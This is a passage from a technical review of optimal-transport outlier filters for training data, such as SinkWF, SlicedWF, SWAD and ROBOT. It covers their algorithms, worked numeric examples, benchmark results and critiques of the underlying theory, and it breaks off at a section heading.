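| 0 and 10 | 3.2 | 0.91 |

The shift is 2/7 of the distance between the groups. Removing both 10s gives the largest shift, twice that from removing the 0 and one 10.

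The result depends on α. If the user sets α to 1/7, the filter removes only one number, so the joint search becomes the leave-one-out search and removes 0, which is a correct number.

### From subsets to weights

There are only 21 ways to remove two of seven numbers, but there are about 10<sup>90</sup> ways to remove 75 samples (15% contamination) from a dataset of 500. Xu and colleagues state without proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of samples n.

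They therefore replace the choice of a set with a choice of weights. Each sample x<sub>i</sub> gets a weight p<sub>i</sub>, and the problem becomes

$$\max_p\ W_1\Big(\hat P,\ \sum_i p_i\delta_{x_i}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i=1,\quad 0\le p_i\le \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)n}.$$

The upper limit, or cap, is the weight of each kept sample once the others are removed. In the seven-number example, every sample starts at 1/7 and the cap is 1/5. If five numbers reach the cap, the other two have a weight of zero, which amounts to removing them.

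Without the cap, the weighting farthest from the full dataset would put all the weight on the sample with the greatest mean distance to the others. That sample is often the worst outlier, so the filter would keep a sample it should remove. In the example, all the weight would go to the 0, at a distance of 38/7, or about 5.43.

This step is called a relaxation because it allows weights between zero and the cap, where the original problem allowed only those two values. *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (Cuturi and Doucet, 2013) shows that the transport cost is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights. Convexity helps when minimising the cost, as that paper does, because every local minimum is also global. Here we maximise the cost, and a convex function can have many separate local maxima. Its highest value over the allowed weights lies at a corner, and the corners are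 exactly the weightings that keep (1 − α)n samples and drop the rest. The relaxed problem therefore has the same best answer as the original and, unlike many relaxations, is just as hard to solve exactly. But it lets the weights change continuously from one subset to another, so we can use a gradient method to increase the cost.

### Softmax, the penalty and the gradient

A gradient step could make a weight negative or change the sum of the weights. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues give each sample an unrestricted parameter b<sub>i</sub> and compute the weights with the softmax function, p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>b<sub>i</sub></sup>/Σ<sub>j</sub>e<sup>b<sub>j</sub></sup>. The weights are then always positive and add up to one.

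Softmax doesn't enforce the cap, so they subtract a penalty for every weight above it. Writing u for the cap, the algorithm climbs

$$F(b)=W_1(\hat P,\hat P_{p(b)})-\beta\sum_i\max(p_i-u,\,0),$$

where P̂<sub>p(b)</sub> is the dataset with the new weights and β sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a little weight from a sample above the cap to one below it can lower W1 by at most that weight times the distance between them, but it saves β times that weight in penalty. A β larger than the greatest distance in the data is therefore enough to make exceeding the cap unprofitable.

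The method also needs the effect of each weight on the transport cost, which is given by the dual potential v<sub>i</sub>. For the exact cost, Cuturi and Doucet prove that an optimal potential is a subgradient, and that it is the ordinary gradient wherever the potential is unique up to a constant. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) proves that the potentials are the gradient of the entropic cost. Using them avoids having to store the intermediate steps of Sinkhorn's algorithm and differentiate through them.

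Suppose that in the seven-number example the five correct values have reached a weight of 0.16 each and the 10s have fallen to 0.10 each. The weighted data now lie to the left of the full dataset, so adding weight on the left increases the distance. Up to a constant, the exact potentials, which give the gradient, are 10 at the value 0; 7, 6, 5 and 4 at the values 3, 4, 5 and 6; and 0 at both 10s. Gradient ascent therefore takes weight from the 10s. The value 0 gains weight fastest until it reaches the cap, and the other correct values then reach it in turn.

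If the initial weights had been larger on the right instead, the potentials would have increased from left to right. The same gradient ascent would then have reduced the weights of the 0 and the 3 to zero and stopped at a shift of 1.57, below the maximum of 1.83. A gradient method can't get past that point because no small change in the weights increases the shift.

### SinkWF

SinkWF carries out this climb with the entropic cost in place of the exact one:

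1. Normalise the data and set up the matrix of distances between all pairs of samples.
2. Give every sample a parameter of 1 plus a small random number, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the experiments. All weights are then nearly equal.
3. Turn the parameters into weights with softmax.
4. Run Sinkhorn's algorithm between the original dataset and the reweighted one, and read off the potential v<sub>i</sub> of each sample.
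5. Subtract β from the potential of every sample above the cap. Call the result a<sub>i</sub>. The gradient for b<sub>i</sub> is p<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub>p<sub>j</sub>a<sub>j</sub>).
6. Move the parameters uphill with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 R times and save the final weights. Most of the experiments use R = 100.
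8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 T times with new random numbers, average the T sets of weights, and remove the αn samples with the smallest averages. The synthetic tests use T = 10.

The gradient in step 5 depends on the difference between a sample's potential and the weighted average, so the unknown constant in the potentials cancels. The gradient also has a factor p<sub>i</sub>, so it is almost zero for a sample whose weight is close to zero. If an early step lowered a good sample's weight that far, plain gradient ascent would have difficulty raising it again. Adam partly offsets this by enlarging steps where gradients are small.

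Step 4 leaves some smoothing in the cost. Once Sinkhorn's algorithm has found a plan, a program could drop the entropy term and use only the plan's transport cost, which is closer to the true W1. *Differential Properties of Sinkhorn Approximation for Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) derives a gradient for this sharper version, but a program can no longer read the gradient directly from the potentials. Xu and colleagues reject the sharper version because its gradient requires either differentiating through every Sinkhorn step or solving a system of equations in time that grows with n³.

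The averaging in step 8 works like a vote between runs. If six of ten runs on the seven numbers drained the 10s and four drained the 0 and the 3, the average weights would be 0.08 for each 10 and 0.12 for the 0 and the 3, and the filter would remove the 10s. If only four runs drained the 10s and six drained the 0 and the 3, the filter would remove the 0 and the 3, even though draining the 10s produces a larger shift. Keeping the run with the highest value of F would avoid this, but the result would then depend on a single run.

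### SlicedWF

SinkWF needs the distance between every pair of samples, which is about 2.5 billion numbers for 50,000 samples. SlicedWF replaces the entropic cost with the sliced-Wasserstein distance and never builds this matrix:

1. Normalise the data and set the starting parameters as in SinkWF.
2. Turn the parameters into weights with softmax.
3. Draw S random directions and project the samples onto each. Xu and colleagues use 3,000 directions for two-dimensional data and 1,000 for the benchmarks.
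4. Compute W1 between the original and reweighted data along each direction, and average the results.
5. Subtract the penalty for weights above the cap, and let the software differentiate the result to obtain the gradient.
6. Update the parameters with Adam.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 R times, with new directions each time, and save the final weights.
8. Repeat the whole climb T times from new starting parameters, average the weights, and remove the αn samples with the smallest averages.

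Step 4 is simple because both datasets contain the same samples and differ only in their weights. One sort per direction serves both. If z<sub>(1)</sub>, …, z<sub>(n)</sub> are the sorted projections and p<sub>(i)</sub> are the weights in the same order, then

$$W_1=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(z_{(k+1)}-z_{(k)}\big)\,\Big|\frac kn-\sum_{i\le k}p_{(i)}\Big|.$$

Each term is the width of a gap times the mass that has to cross it. For the weights of 0.16 and 0.10 in the seven-number example, this gives 0.55. Xu and colleagues write the same quantity as an integral over quantiles.

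### Projecting onto the cap instead of penalising

The penalty adds a setting, β, that the user has to tune. Xu and colleagues also describe a version without it, in which the program replaces the parameters with the nearest set of weights that respects the cap. Adam and Mácha (2019), in *Projections onto the canonical simplex with additional linear inequalities*, show that this takes a single shift followed by clipping:

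$$p_i=\min\big(\max(b_i-s,\,0),\,u\big),$$

where the same s applies to every sample and makes the weights add up to one. With a cap of 0.5 and parameters 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the shift is 0.05 and the weights are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The total never increases as s grows, so a program can find s by repeatedly halving an interval. Adam and Mácha's own algorithm sorts the points at which a weight reaches one of its limits and walks through them, which takes a time of order n log n.

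This version is easier to set up but usually ranks samples less well. Across fourteen tabular benchmark datasets, the mean AUC-ROC falls from 0.76 to 0.64 for SinkWF and from 0.77 to 0.68 for SlicedWF. On the half-circles with a distant cluster and 5% contamination, SinkWF's AUC-PR drops from 1.00 to 0.24. SlicedWF improves slightly on the twelve molecular datasets, from 0.54 to 0.58.

Clipping may be part of the problem, because every sample at zero or at the cap has a gradient of zero, and samples at the same limit tie in the ranking. Step sizes are also harder to choose with projection, because a suitable step depends on the size of the dataset. In a set of 500 samples, the cap is about 0.002, so a step of 0.01 is several times larger than the cap. Adding 0.01 to a softmax parameter raises the weight by about 1% whatever the size of the dataset.

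### Estimating α from the largest gap

The user often doesn't know α, so Xu and colleagues also propose a rule that updates it during the climb. It starts from a guess such as 0.1. After each step, the program sorts the weights from largest to smallest and finds the largest drop between neighbours. If that drop comes after the k-th weight, the new estimate is

$$\alpha=1-\frac kn.$$

The rule assumes that clean samples get high weights and corrupted samples get low ones, with a clear gap between the two groups. If the seven sorted weights are 0.20, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.02, the largest drop comes after the fifth, so α = 2/7.

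The estimate of α also affects the climb, because α sets the cap on each weight. This makes the early steps risky, since the weights are still almost equal and the largest gap among nearly random values tends to lie at one end of the list. If the gap comes after the first weight, the estimate jumps to 1 − 1/n and the cap rises to one, where it has no effect. The printed rule has no upper limit on α to prevent this.

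Estimating α instead of using its true value barely changes SinkWF's mean scores on Xu and colleagues' molecular data but lowers them on the tabular datasets, although Xu and colleagues say that it hardly affects performance. On the molecular data, the mean AUC-ROC is 0.62 with the automatic rule and 0.61 with the true α, and the mean AUC-PR is 0.10 in both cases. On the tabular datasets, the mean AUC-ROC falls from 0.76 to 0.71 and the mean AUC-PR from 0.42 to 0.28. The AUC-PR falls from 0.99 to 0.51 on breastw, a set of breast cancer records, but rises from 0.03 to 0.11 on pendigits, a set of handwritten digits.

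These scores measure only the ranking. A user who relies on the rule also needs the estimated rate to be accurate, because it determines how many samples the filter removes. The paper's tables don't compare the estimated rates with the true ones.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Xu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for a simplified version of the climb, which uses the exact W1 and plain gradient steps of a fixed size γ. It assumes that from some step r<sub>0</sub> onward the parameters stay in a bounded region where three conditions hold:

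- The optimal dual potential is unique once its values are shifted to add up to zero.
- The same samples stay above the cap throughout, and no weight equals the cap.
- The potential changes smoothly with the weights, at a bounded rate.

Under these conditions, the gradient of F can't change faster than some constant L times the distance moved. If γ is below 2/L, the smallest gradient over R steps satisfies

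$$\min_r\lVert\nabla F(b_r)\rVert\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{D_{\max}-F(b_{r_0})}{(\gamma-L\gamma^2/2)\,R}},$$

where D<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance between two samples. The proof is a budget argument. Every step raises F by at least (γ − Lγ²/2) times the squared gradient, and F can never exceed D<sub>max</sub>, so only a limited number of steps can have a large gradient. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√R, which means that halving it takes four times as many steps.

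A small gradient shows that the climb has nearly levelled off, but not that the weights are close to the best subset, or even to any subset. For example, the climb that takes weight away from the 0 and the 3 also levels off.

The conditions are also stricter than they look. Cuturi and Doucet's result means that the exact cost consists of finitely many flat pieces, each with its own potential. If the potential is unique and continuous throughout a connected region, it must be the same throughout that region. The theorem therefore covers only a part of the ascent that stays on a single flat piece.

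If β is larger than D<sub>max</sub>, the parameters must leave the region after a limited number of steps, and the bound then stops applying. For the gradient to reach zero, samples above the cap would need potentials exactly β higher than those below it, but the potentials of two samples never differ by more than the distance between them. If no sample is above the cap, all potentials would have to be equal, which happens only at equal weights, where the potential isn't unique. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this consequence.

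SinkWF avoids the flat pieces because entropic smoothing rounds off the edges between them, but the theorem doesn't cover the entropic cost, Adam's steps or SlicedWF's changing directions. The paper's separate statistical guarantee applies to the exact maximiser, which neither algorithm is sure to find.

### When the best subset is the wrong one

On Xu and colleagues' synthetic data, the joint algorithms usually beat SinkMarg. In the half-circle test where SinkMarg did badly at 5% contamination, SinkWF had an AUC-PR of 1.00 and SlicedWF had 0.99. The exact leave-one-out score would do just as well there, so this result isn't clear evidence for the joint criterion.

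The test with two circles and a hidden cluster is harder. With 75 corrupted samples, SinkWF reaches an AUC-PR of 0.92 and SlicedWF only 0.41, which is below SinkMarg. A rough calculation suggests that maximizing the exact objective would not select this cluster. If the inner circle has 0.8 times the radius of the outer one, the default in the software that generated the data, the cluster is on average about 1.05 units from the clean samples. Removing the 75 good samples on the opposite side of the circles gives a W1 distance of at least 1.14 between the removed and kept groups, because W1 is never smaller than the distance between the groups' means. An algorithm that found the true maximum would therefore probably do worse on this test than SinkWF.

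SinkWF may succeed because it stops at a lower peak. Once the cluster has lost its weight, a sample's exact potential is roughly its distance from the cluster. The cluster's members then have the lowest potentials, so further steps keep their weights low. SlicedWF could reach a similar peak on some runs, which would fit its uneven results.

Smoothing probably helps SinkWF find that peak. When the weights are nearly equal, the entropic potential is lowest where samples are densest, as in the approximation for SinkMarg, so the first steps take weight from the packed cluster. This would also explain why SinkWF's AUC-PR on the circles is only 0.33 at 5% contamination, when the cluster has a third as many samples.

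Some of the paper's settings would keep the weights near that starting point throughout the optimization. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. At 0.0001, the lowest rate tried for SinkWF on the synthetic data, a hundred steps change a weight by only about 1%, while the cap at 15% contamination is 18% above the starting weight. The final cut would then rank samples by their early gradients, long before the weights had settled on a subset. The benchmark tests also included a rate of 10<sup>−7</sup>, at which a hundred steps change the parameters by about a hundredth of the size of the random numbers added at the start, so the ranking would be mostly noise.

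## Random projections: what they save and what they lose

SWAD and SlicedWF measure transport along random directions because one-dimensional distances can be computed just by sorting. This saves computation but gives a weaker signal, and the published tests don't fully separate the effect of slicing from the effect of the algorithms built around it.

### Memory and sorting

Unlike exact and entropic transport, slicing doesn't need a table of distances between every pair of samples. The figures below are for one transport distance with n = 10,000 samples, four bytes per number and 1,000 directions.

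| Method | Numbers stored | Memory | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transport | 100 million | 400 MB | Time grows roughly with n³ |
| Entropic transport | 100 million | 400 MB | 200 million multiplications per Sinkhorn round |
| Slicing, one direction at a time | 10,000 | 40 kB | 133 million comparisons to sort |
| Slicing, all directions at once | 10 million | 40 MB | 133 million comparisons to sort |

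Sorting n values takes about n log₂ n comparisons, which is 133,000 per direction here. All 1,000 sorts together take less computation than one Sinkhorn round, and Sinkhorn's algorithm may need hundreds of rounds.

Computing the projections takes more work than sorting them once the samples have more than about a dozen features. Each projected value takes one multiplication per feature, so 300 features bring the total to 3 billion multiplications. SlicedWF repeats this work at every step because it keeps drawing new directions.

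If a program handles all directions at once, slicing uses more memory than the full table of pairwise distances whenever there are more directions than samples, because the program stores one value per sample and direction. The two-dimensional tests by Xu and colleagues used 500 samples and 3,000 directions, which gives 1.5 million projected values, compared with 250,000 distances in the full table.

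Entropic transport can also avoid storing the table by recomputing distances as needed, though the running time still grows with n². For 70,000 images, where the table would take almost 20 GB, Xu and colleagues ran SinkWF with GeomLoss, a memory-efficient library.

### How many distances SWAD needs

With 10,000 samples, 150 comparisons per sample and 40 directions, SWAD computes 1.5 million sliced distances, which require 60 million one-dimensional distances. Computing each one-dimensional distance involves sorting two lists of nearly 10,000 values, for a total of about 16 trillion sorting comparisons. By contrast, ten SlicedWF climbs of 100 steps with 1,000 directions need one million one-dimensional distances.

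Doubling the dataset slightly more than quadruples SWAD's work, because there are twice as many candidates and every list is twice as long. FEAD would need only 1.5 million pairwise distances between samples. Sorting each projection once and storing running totals would reduce SWAD's work to 40 sorts and 60 million subtractions.

### Splitting the data with sSWAD

Pallage and Lesage-Landry instead speed SWAD up by running it on smaller pieces of the data. Their variant, smart split-SWAD or sSWAD, works as follows:

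1. Group the samples into a few clusters (three or four in the experiments).
2. Divide each cluster at random into equal parts, again three or four.
3. Build each split by taking one part from every cluster, so that it resembles the whole dataset.
4. Run SWAD on all splits in parallel, with the number of comparisons per sample and the threshold ε both multiplied by the split's share of the data.
5. Combine the samples flagged in each split.

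Splitting the 10,000 samples into four groups gives each sample 37 or 38 comparisons instead of 150, on lists a quarter as long. This cuts the total work by a factor of about 16, and running the groups on four processors cuts the running time by another factor of four.

Fewer comparisons make the vote noisier. If a sample would get 85% of the votes when compared with every other sample, SWAD should keep it under a 90% voting threshold. With 150 random comparisons, the filter wrongly flags such a sample about 5% of the time, and with 37 the rate rises to 17%.

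The threshold scaling is a more serious problem because it goes in the wrong direction. Each sample has more weight in a smaller split. By Pallage and Lesage-Landry's own Lemma 1, the order-1 distance between two reduced datasets grows about fourfold when the data shrinks to a quarter. The threshold should therefore grow about fourfold, but the printed rule divides it by four.

Suppose ε is set so that two samples in the full dataset of 10,000 must be 10 units apart to produce a vote. In a split of 2,500, the printed rule lowers that cut-off to 0.62 units, about one-sixteenth of the original. At order 2, the distance for an isolated outlier roughly doubles in the split, so it passes the lowered threshold eight times as easily. Pallage and Lesage-Landry give no derivation for the rule.

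This probably did little harm in their experiments, because they tuned ε for sSWAD itself, over a range from e<sup>−12</sup> to e. But a user who tuned ε on the full data and then switched to splits to save time could lose many good samples.

Pallage and Lesage-Landry compared five options on six regression datasets, rescaling the prediction errors so that the best option scored 0 and the worst scored 1. The average was 0.53 for sSWAD, 0.51 for no filtering and 0.38 for FEAD. sSWAD was therefore slower than FEAD without being more accurate, and it did no better than leaving the data unfiltered. It may have done worse because it had five settings to tune in 100 trials, while FEAD had three to tune in the same number.

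### How an outlier fades

A random direction in many dimensions points mostly away from any particular feature. For a large number of features d, the average length of a unit vector's projection is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

which is 0.25 for d = 10, 0.08 for d = 100 and 0.046 for d = 300.

Suppose clean data has 300 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an error adds 10 to one feature of an ordinary sample. The error is obvious in that feature, but projecting the data onto a random direction shifts the sample by only 0.46 on average, while the clean data still has a standard deviation of about 1. The shift exceeds 2 in only about one direction in 1,900.

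The number of features is not the whole explanation. If V is the sum of the variances of all features, a random projection of the clean data has a standard deviation of about √(V/d). Dividing the average shift from a displacement of length D by this spread gives

$$\frac{D\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}}{\sqrt{V/d}}\approx 0.8\,\frac{D}{\sqrt V}.$$

The number of dimensions cancels out when an outlier's projected shift is divided by the projected spread of the data. Random projections therefore hide an outlier when its displacement is small compared with the total spread, as when many features vary but the error affects only one. If the error had added 10 to all 300 features, the average projected shift would be about eight standard deviations.

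Across 1,000 random directions, even the faint outlier's projection lands more than three standard deviations from the centre about nine times, compared with about three for a clean sample.

Full transport distances have the same crowding problem. In this example, two clean samples are typically 24.5 units apart, and the outlier is typically 26.5 units from a clean sample, only 8% farther. Xu and colleagues call the entropic transport in SinkWF "inherently dimension-free", but that overstates its advantage, because the transport is computed from these same distances.

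At order 1, slicing with enough directions multiplies every distance by the same constant, so it adds no further loss to a comparison of two reduced datasets, and the 8% difference remains. With S random directions, the estimate has a relative error of about 0.76/√S in any dimension. The error is 2.4% for 1,000 directions but 12% for the 40 used in sSWAD, which is enough to obscure the difference within a single vote.

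Xu and colleagues write in one place that the number of random directions a filter needs generally scales with the dimension d, and in another that the signal fades unless the number grows exponentially. The exponential claim is right if at least one random direction has to line up with the displacement. In 300 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10<sup>19</sup> lies within 60 degrees of a given line. But estimating the average shift of a sample doesn't require any direction to line up that closely.

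Theory gives only a weak upper bound on the full distance in terms of the sliced distance. Pallage and Lesage-Landry quote a theorem that bounds the full distance, W1, by a constant times the sliced distance raised to the power 1/(d + 1). At d = 300, halving that bound would require a sliced distance smaller by a factor of 2<sup>301</sup>, so the theorem provides almost no assurance that the full distance is small when the sliced distance is small.

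### Points that no projection exposes

Projection can hide a bad sample that is surrounded by clean data, even in two dimensions. If 1,000 clean samples are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and one bad sample is at the centre, the nearest clean sample is one unit away from it. But in any one-dimensional projection, the clean samples spread across the interval from −1 to 1, and the bad sample has neighbours about 0.003 units away on either side, so it doesn't look isolated. Order-2 SWAD also fails here because it relies on gaps between projected samples.

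A group of hidden samples is easier to detect because it adds a small bump to every projection. SlicedWF can use these bumps, but often did so poorly in Xu and colleagues' tests. When 15% of the samples formed a small cluster close to the two half-circles, SlicedWF had an AUC-PR of 0.58, against 1.00 for SinkWF. Its results also varied widely between runs.

A shortage of directions can't explain this gap, since 3,000 directions spread evenly over a plane would be only 0.06 degrees apart. SlicedWF also lacks the entropic smoothing that probably helps SinkWF find dense clusters, so the two methods differ in more than their use of projections.

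### Toxic molecules and masked digits

The Tox21 experiment is Xu and colleagues' main evidence that slicing fails in high dimensions. It uses 7,823 molecules, which a pretrained model called Mol2vec converts to 300-dimensional vectors. Twelve sets of labels, each from a different toxicity test, mark between 2.4% and 12% of the molecules as anomalies. SlicedWF, using 1,000 directions, reached an AUC-ROC between 0.50 and 0.59, close to guessing, while SinkWF ranged from 0.51 to 0.77.

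Most of SinkWF's lead over SlicedWF comes from two tests of the androgen receptor, where SinkWF scored 0.76 and 0.77 and SlicedWF scored 0.56 and 0.51. On the other ten tests, SinkWF averaged 0.58 and SlicedWF averaged 0.54.

Xu and colleagues conclude that 1,000 directions are too few for 300 dimensions. Their supplement weakens this explanation. When they replaced the penalty on large weights with projection onto the cap, SlicedWF overtook SinkWF with the same number of directions:

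| How the filter enforces the cap | SlicedWF AUC-ROC | SinkWF AUC-ROC | SlicedWF AUC-PR | SinkWF AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Projection onto the cap | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

These AUC-PR values are all low, and chance level is 0.06. At least part of SlicedWF's weak result with the penalty must come from the optimisation. One-dimensional views can also work on this data. COPOD, a detector that measures how extreme a sample is in each feature separately, scored 0.71 and 0.75 on the two androgen tests.

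The twelve tests are also not fully independent, because they use the same 7,823 vectors. An unsupervised filter gets the same points each time, with no information about which kind of toxicity the labels describe. Only α and the tuned settings change between tests. A ranking that works for the androgen tests may be useless for the others, and a low average score could mean either that the filter missed unusual molecules or that the toxic molecules weren't unusual.

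Slicing worked much better on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Xu and colleagues corrupted images by masking either the top half or a random quarter of each. With 3,000 directions and the penalty, SlicedWF had an AUC-ROC and AUC-PR of 1.00 for both kinds of mask at 5% and 15% contamination. SinkWF matched this at 15%, but at 5% its AUC-PR was only 0.71 with the quarter-image masks.

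These images have more than twice as many dimensions as the molecules, so dimension alone doesn't determine the outcome. A mask changes 196 or 392 pixels at once, so the displacement is large compared with the normal variation between digits. A fault in a single pixel would be much harder to detect.

### Looking for the best direction

The max-sliced distance uses only the direction with the largest one-dimensional distance instead of averaging over all directions. This could help a great deal when many bad samples are shifted the same way. Suppose 300 of 7,823 samples have an error of 10 in the same feature and their other 299 features are unchanged. The best direction shows the full shift of 10, while the 300 most extreme clean samples along a typical direction lie, on average, only a little over 2 from the centre.

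The search helps less with a lone outlier. In 300 dimensions, a clean sample is about 17 units from the centre, so it also looks extreme along the direction that points at it. The sample with the error is about 20 units from the centre, so the search would have to separate 20 from 17 instead of 10 from 1.

No published training-data filter appears to use the max-sliced distance. The most similar method Xu and colleagues tested is a spectral filter by Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, which repeatedly finds the direction in which the data varies most and removes samples that lie far out along it. It scored 0.50 on all twelve Tox21 tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to natural variation between clean molecules, which determines the main direction and masks the anomalies. A max-sliced filter compares removed samples with kept ones, so it wouldn't behave identically, but it could also select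 a direction that reflects the structure of the clean data.

Another option is to learn a better space before slicing. *Projected Sliced Wasserstein Autoencoder-based Hyperspectral Images Anomaly Detection* (2021) does this for images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. A sliced distance compares the distribution of the codes with a chosen target. The method uses sliced transport to detect anomalies, but the distance shapes the codes rather than measuring how far the dataset shifts when a sample is removed.

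### What the theory promises

Slicing weakens the signal, but it also reduces the random error from having a limited number of samples. In Xu and colleagues' theoretical results, the sampling error of full W1 falls in proportion to n<sup>−1/d</sup>. For the molecules, this factor is 0.97, so thousands of samples barely reduce the error. For a one-dimensional distance between samples from a distribution with light tails, the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, a factor of 0.011.

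Similar results hold for deliberate corruption. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) analyzes how accurately anyone could recover a distribution after an attacker changes a share ε of it. If the clean data has finite variance and σ limits its spread, the lowest achievable error in W1 scales as σ√(dε) for full transport and σ√ε for sliced transport. At d = 300 and ε = 5%, these are 3.9σ and 0.22σ, ignoring constant factors.

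The gap between the bounds is less impressive than it looks for the averaged sliced distance. The bounds differ by a factor of √300, or about 17, but averaging over directions also reduces the measured size of a simple displacement by a factor of about 22. An estimate can therefore have a smaller sliced error without being any closer to the clean data in the full Wasserstein distance.

The max-sliced distance doesn't shrink such a displacement and is also easier to analyse. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) obtains a suboptimal finite-sample bound for the averaged distance because a key step in its proof covers only the max-sliced one. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) studies a stronger attacker, who replaces some samples and also makes small changes to the rest. It measures those small changes with a distance that projects onto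 k dimensions instead of one, which becomes full transport when k = d. These guarantees apply to estimates of a distribution, not to the selection of samples that SWAD or SlicedWF removes.

### Leaving distant points unmoved

Partial transport is another way to deal with outliers. Nguyen defines it as the plan that moves only a fixed amount of mass, at the lowest total transport cost, and leaves the rest where it is. A related version, optimal partial transport, adds a penalty of λ for each unit of mass left unmatched in either dataset. It therefore doesn't match two points to each other if the transport cost between them exceeds 2λ.

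If every number in the earlier example (0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4) instead has a mass of one, ordinary transport has to move the 10 to the 4, a distance of 6. With λ = 1, the penalty for leaving both unmatched is only 2, so the plan drops them. The 4 is a correct value, but it is dropped because it has no partner nearby.

*Sliced Optimal Partial Transport* (2022) solves partial transport along one direction at a time and averages the results. It proves that the average is still a metric and reports that the method is robust to noise. Partial transport belongs to a wider family called unbalanced transport, which relaxes, in different ways, the rule that all mass must be transported. Sliced versions of these distances take less computation, but no published work appears to have tested them as filters for training data.

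A filter based on sliced partial transport would need a rule for combining directions, since a sample can be unmatched in one projection and matched in the next. It could count how often each sample goes unmatched. The outlier with an error in one of 300 features would usually land among clean samples and be matched, so the filter would still often miss faint outliers. It would also need a second dataset for comparison, because when a dataset is compared with itself, every sample matches itself at distance zero.

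## Comparing the training data with a trusted set

SWAD, FEAD and Wasserstein Filtering all compare a dataset with a reduced or reweighted copy of itself, so corruption can appear on both sides of the comparison. Using a trusted set, which the user knows to be clean, keeps corruption out of one side. Trusted sets are usually small because someone has to check every sample. Some filters leave training mass unmatched if its transport cost to the trusted set is too high. Others transport all the mass and score each training sample by how the total transport cost changes with that sample's weight.

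### Paying to drop mass

Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, a paper that shares its main title with the one by Nietert and colleagues, call their method ROBOT. It lets the plan change the weights of the training samples before moving them, but charges for every change:

$$\min_{\pi,s}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1 .$$

Here s lists the changes in weight, which must add up to zero and leave no weight negative. The term ‖s‖<sub>1</sub> is all the weight removed plus all the weight added, which is twice the total variation distance between the old and new weights. The trusted samples keep their weights. Weight taken from a training sample can be placed anywhere, including at the location of a trusted sample, where its transport distance is zero.

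For each unit of mass, the plan can therefore pay the distance C<sub>ij</sub> or pay 2λ, half for removing the unit and half for adding it back where it is needed. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the problem has the same minimum as ordinary transport with a capped cost, min(C<sub>ij</sub>, 2λ). An existing transport solver can handle the capped version without any changes, and its plan shows which samples are outliers:

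1. Compute the cost of every pair of training and trusted samples, and lower every cost above 2λ to 2λ.
2. Solve the transport problem with these costs.
3. Delete any mass that the plan moves between a pair whose original cost was above 2λ.
4. Flag each training sample that has no mass left.

Sinkhorn's algorithm gives every pair some mass, so with entropic transport the filter flags samples with less than 1/n² mass left.

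In this example, the training points are 1, 2 and 10, the trusted points are 1, 2 and 3, and λ = 2, so the cap is 4. The table shows the original distances, with the capped value in brackets where it differs.

| Training point | To trusted 1 | To trusted 2 | To trusted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 (4) | 8 (4) | 7 (4) |

The optimal plan leaves 1 and 2 where they are and moves the 10 to the 3. Each point has a weight of 1/3, so the capped cost is 4/3, compared with 7/3 for ordinary transport. The original distance from 10 to 3 is above the cap, so step 3 deletes all the mass at 10 and step 4 flags that point. The penalty version removes a weight of 1/3 at 10 and adds 1/3 at 3, which gives the same cost, λ × 2/3 = 4/3.

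A stray point at 6 would be kept because it is only 3 units from the trusted point at 3. The point at 10 would also be kept if λ were 4, since the cap would then be 8. Mukherjee and colleagues write that raising λ adds to the set of outliers, but under their own rule it raises the cap, so fewer pairs exceed it.

The cap also limits how much corruption can distort the distance. Corrupting a share α of the data can raise W1 without limit, but it can add at most 2λα to the capped cost.

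ROBOT has the same cut-off of 2λ as optimal partial transport. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the version of partial transport that moves a fixed share of the mass has to drop the rest even when the data contain no outliers. For example, a plan that moves 90% of a clean dataset discards the other 10%.

### Setting the cap

Mukherjee and colleagues also use the trusted set to choose the cap, 2λ. They draw two samples from it, compute the ordinary transport plan between them, and set 2λ to the 99th percentile of the distances between matched points. Nearly all matched pairs of clean points are closer together than this cap.

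A test of ROBOT used handwritten digits from MNIST. The trusted set had 10,000 images of the digits 0 to 4. The data to be filtered had 8,000 other images of the same digits and 2,000 images of the digits 5 to 9, which counted as outliers. ROBOT classified 86% of the images correctly with an exact solver and 90% with Sinkhorn's algorithm.

A filter that flags nothing would score 80%, so these accuracies are less impressive than they look. The Sinkhorn version missed 950 of the 2,000 outliers and flagged 118 of the 8,000 good images. It caught only about half of the outliers, but about 90% of the images it flagged were outliers. Nearly a third of the outliers it missed were nines, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest this may be because a nine looks like a four.

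### Softer penalties and harder zeros

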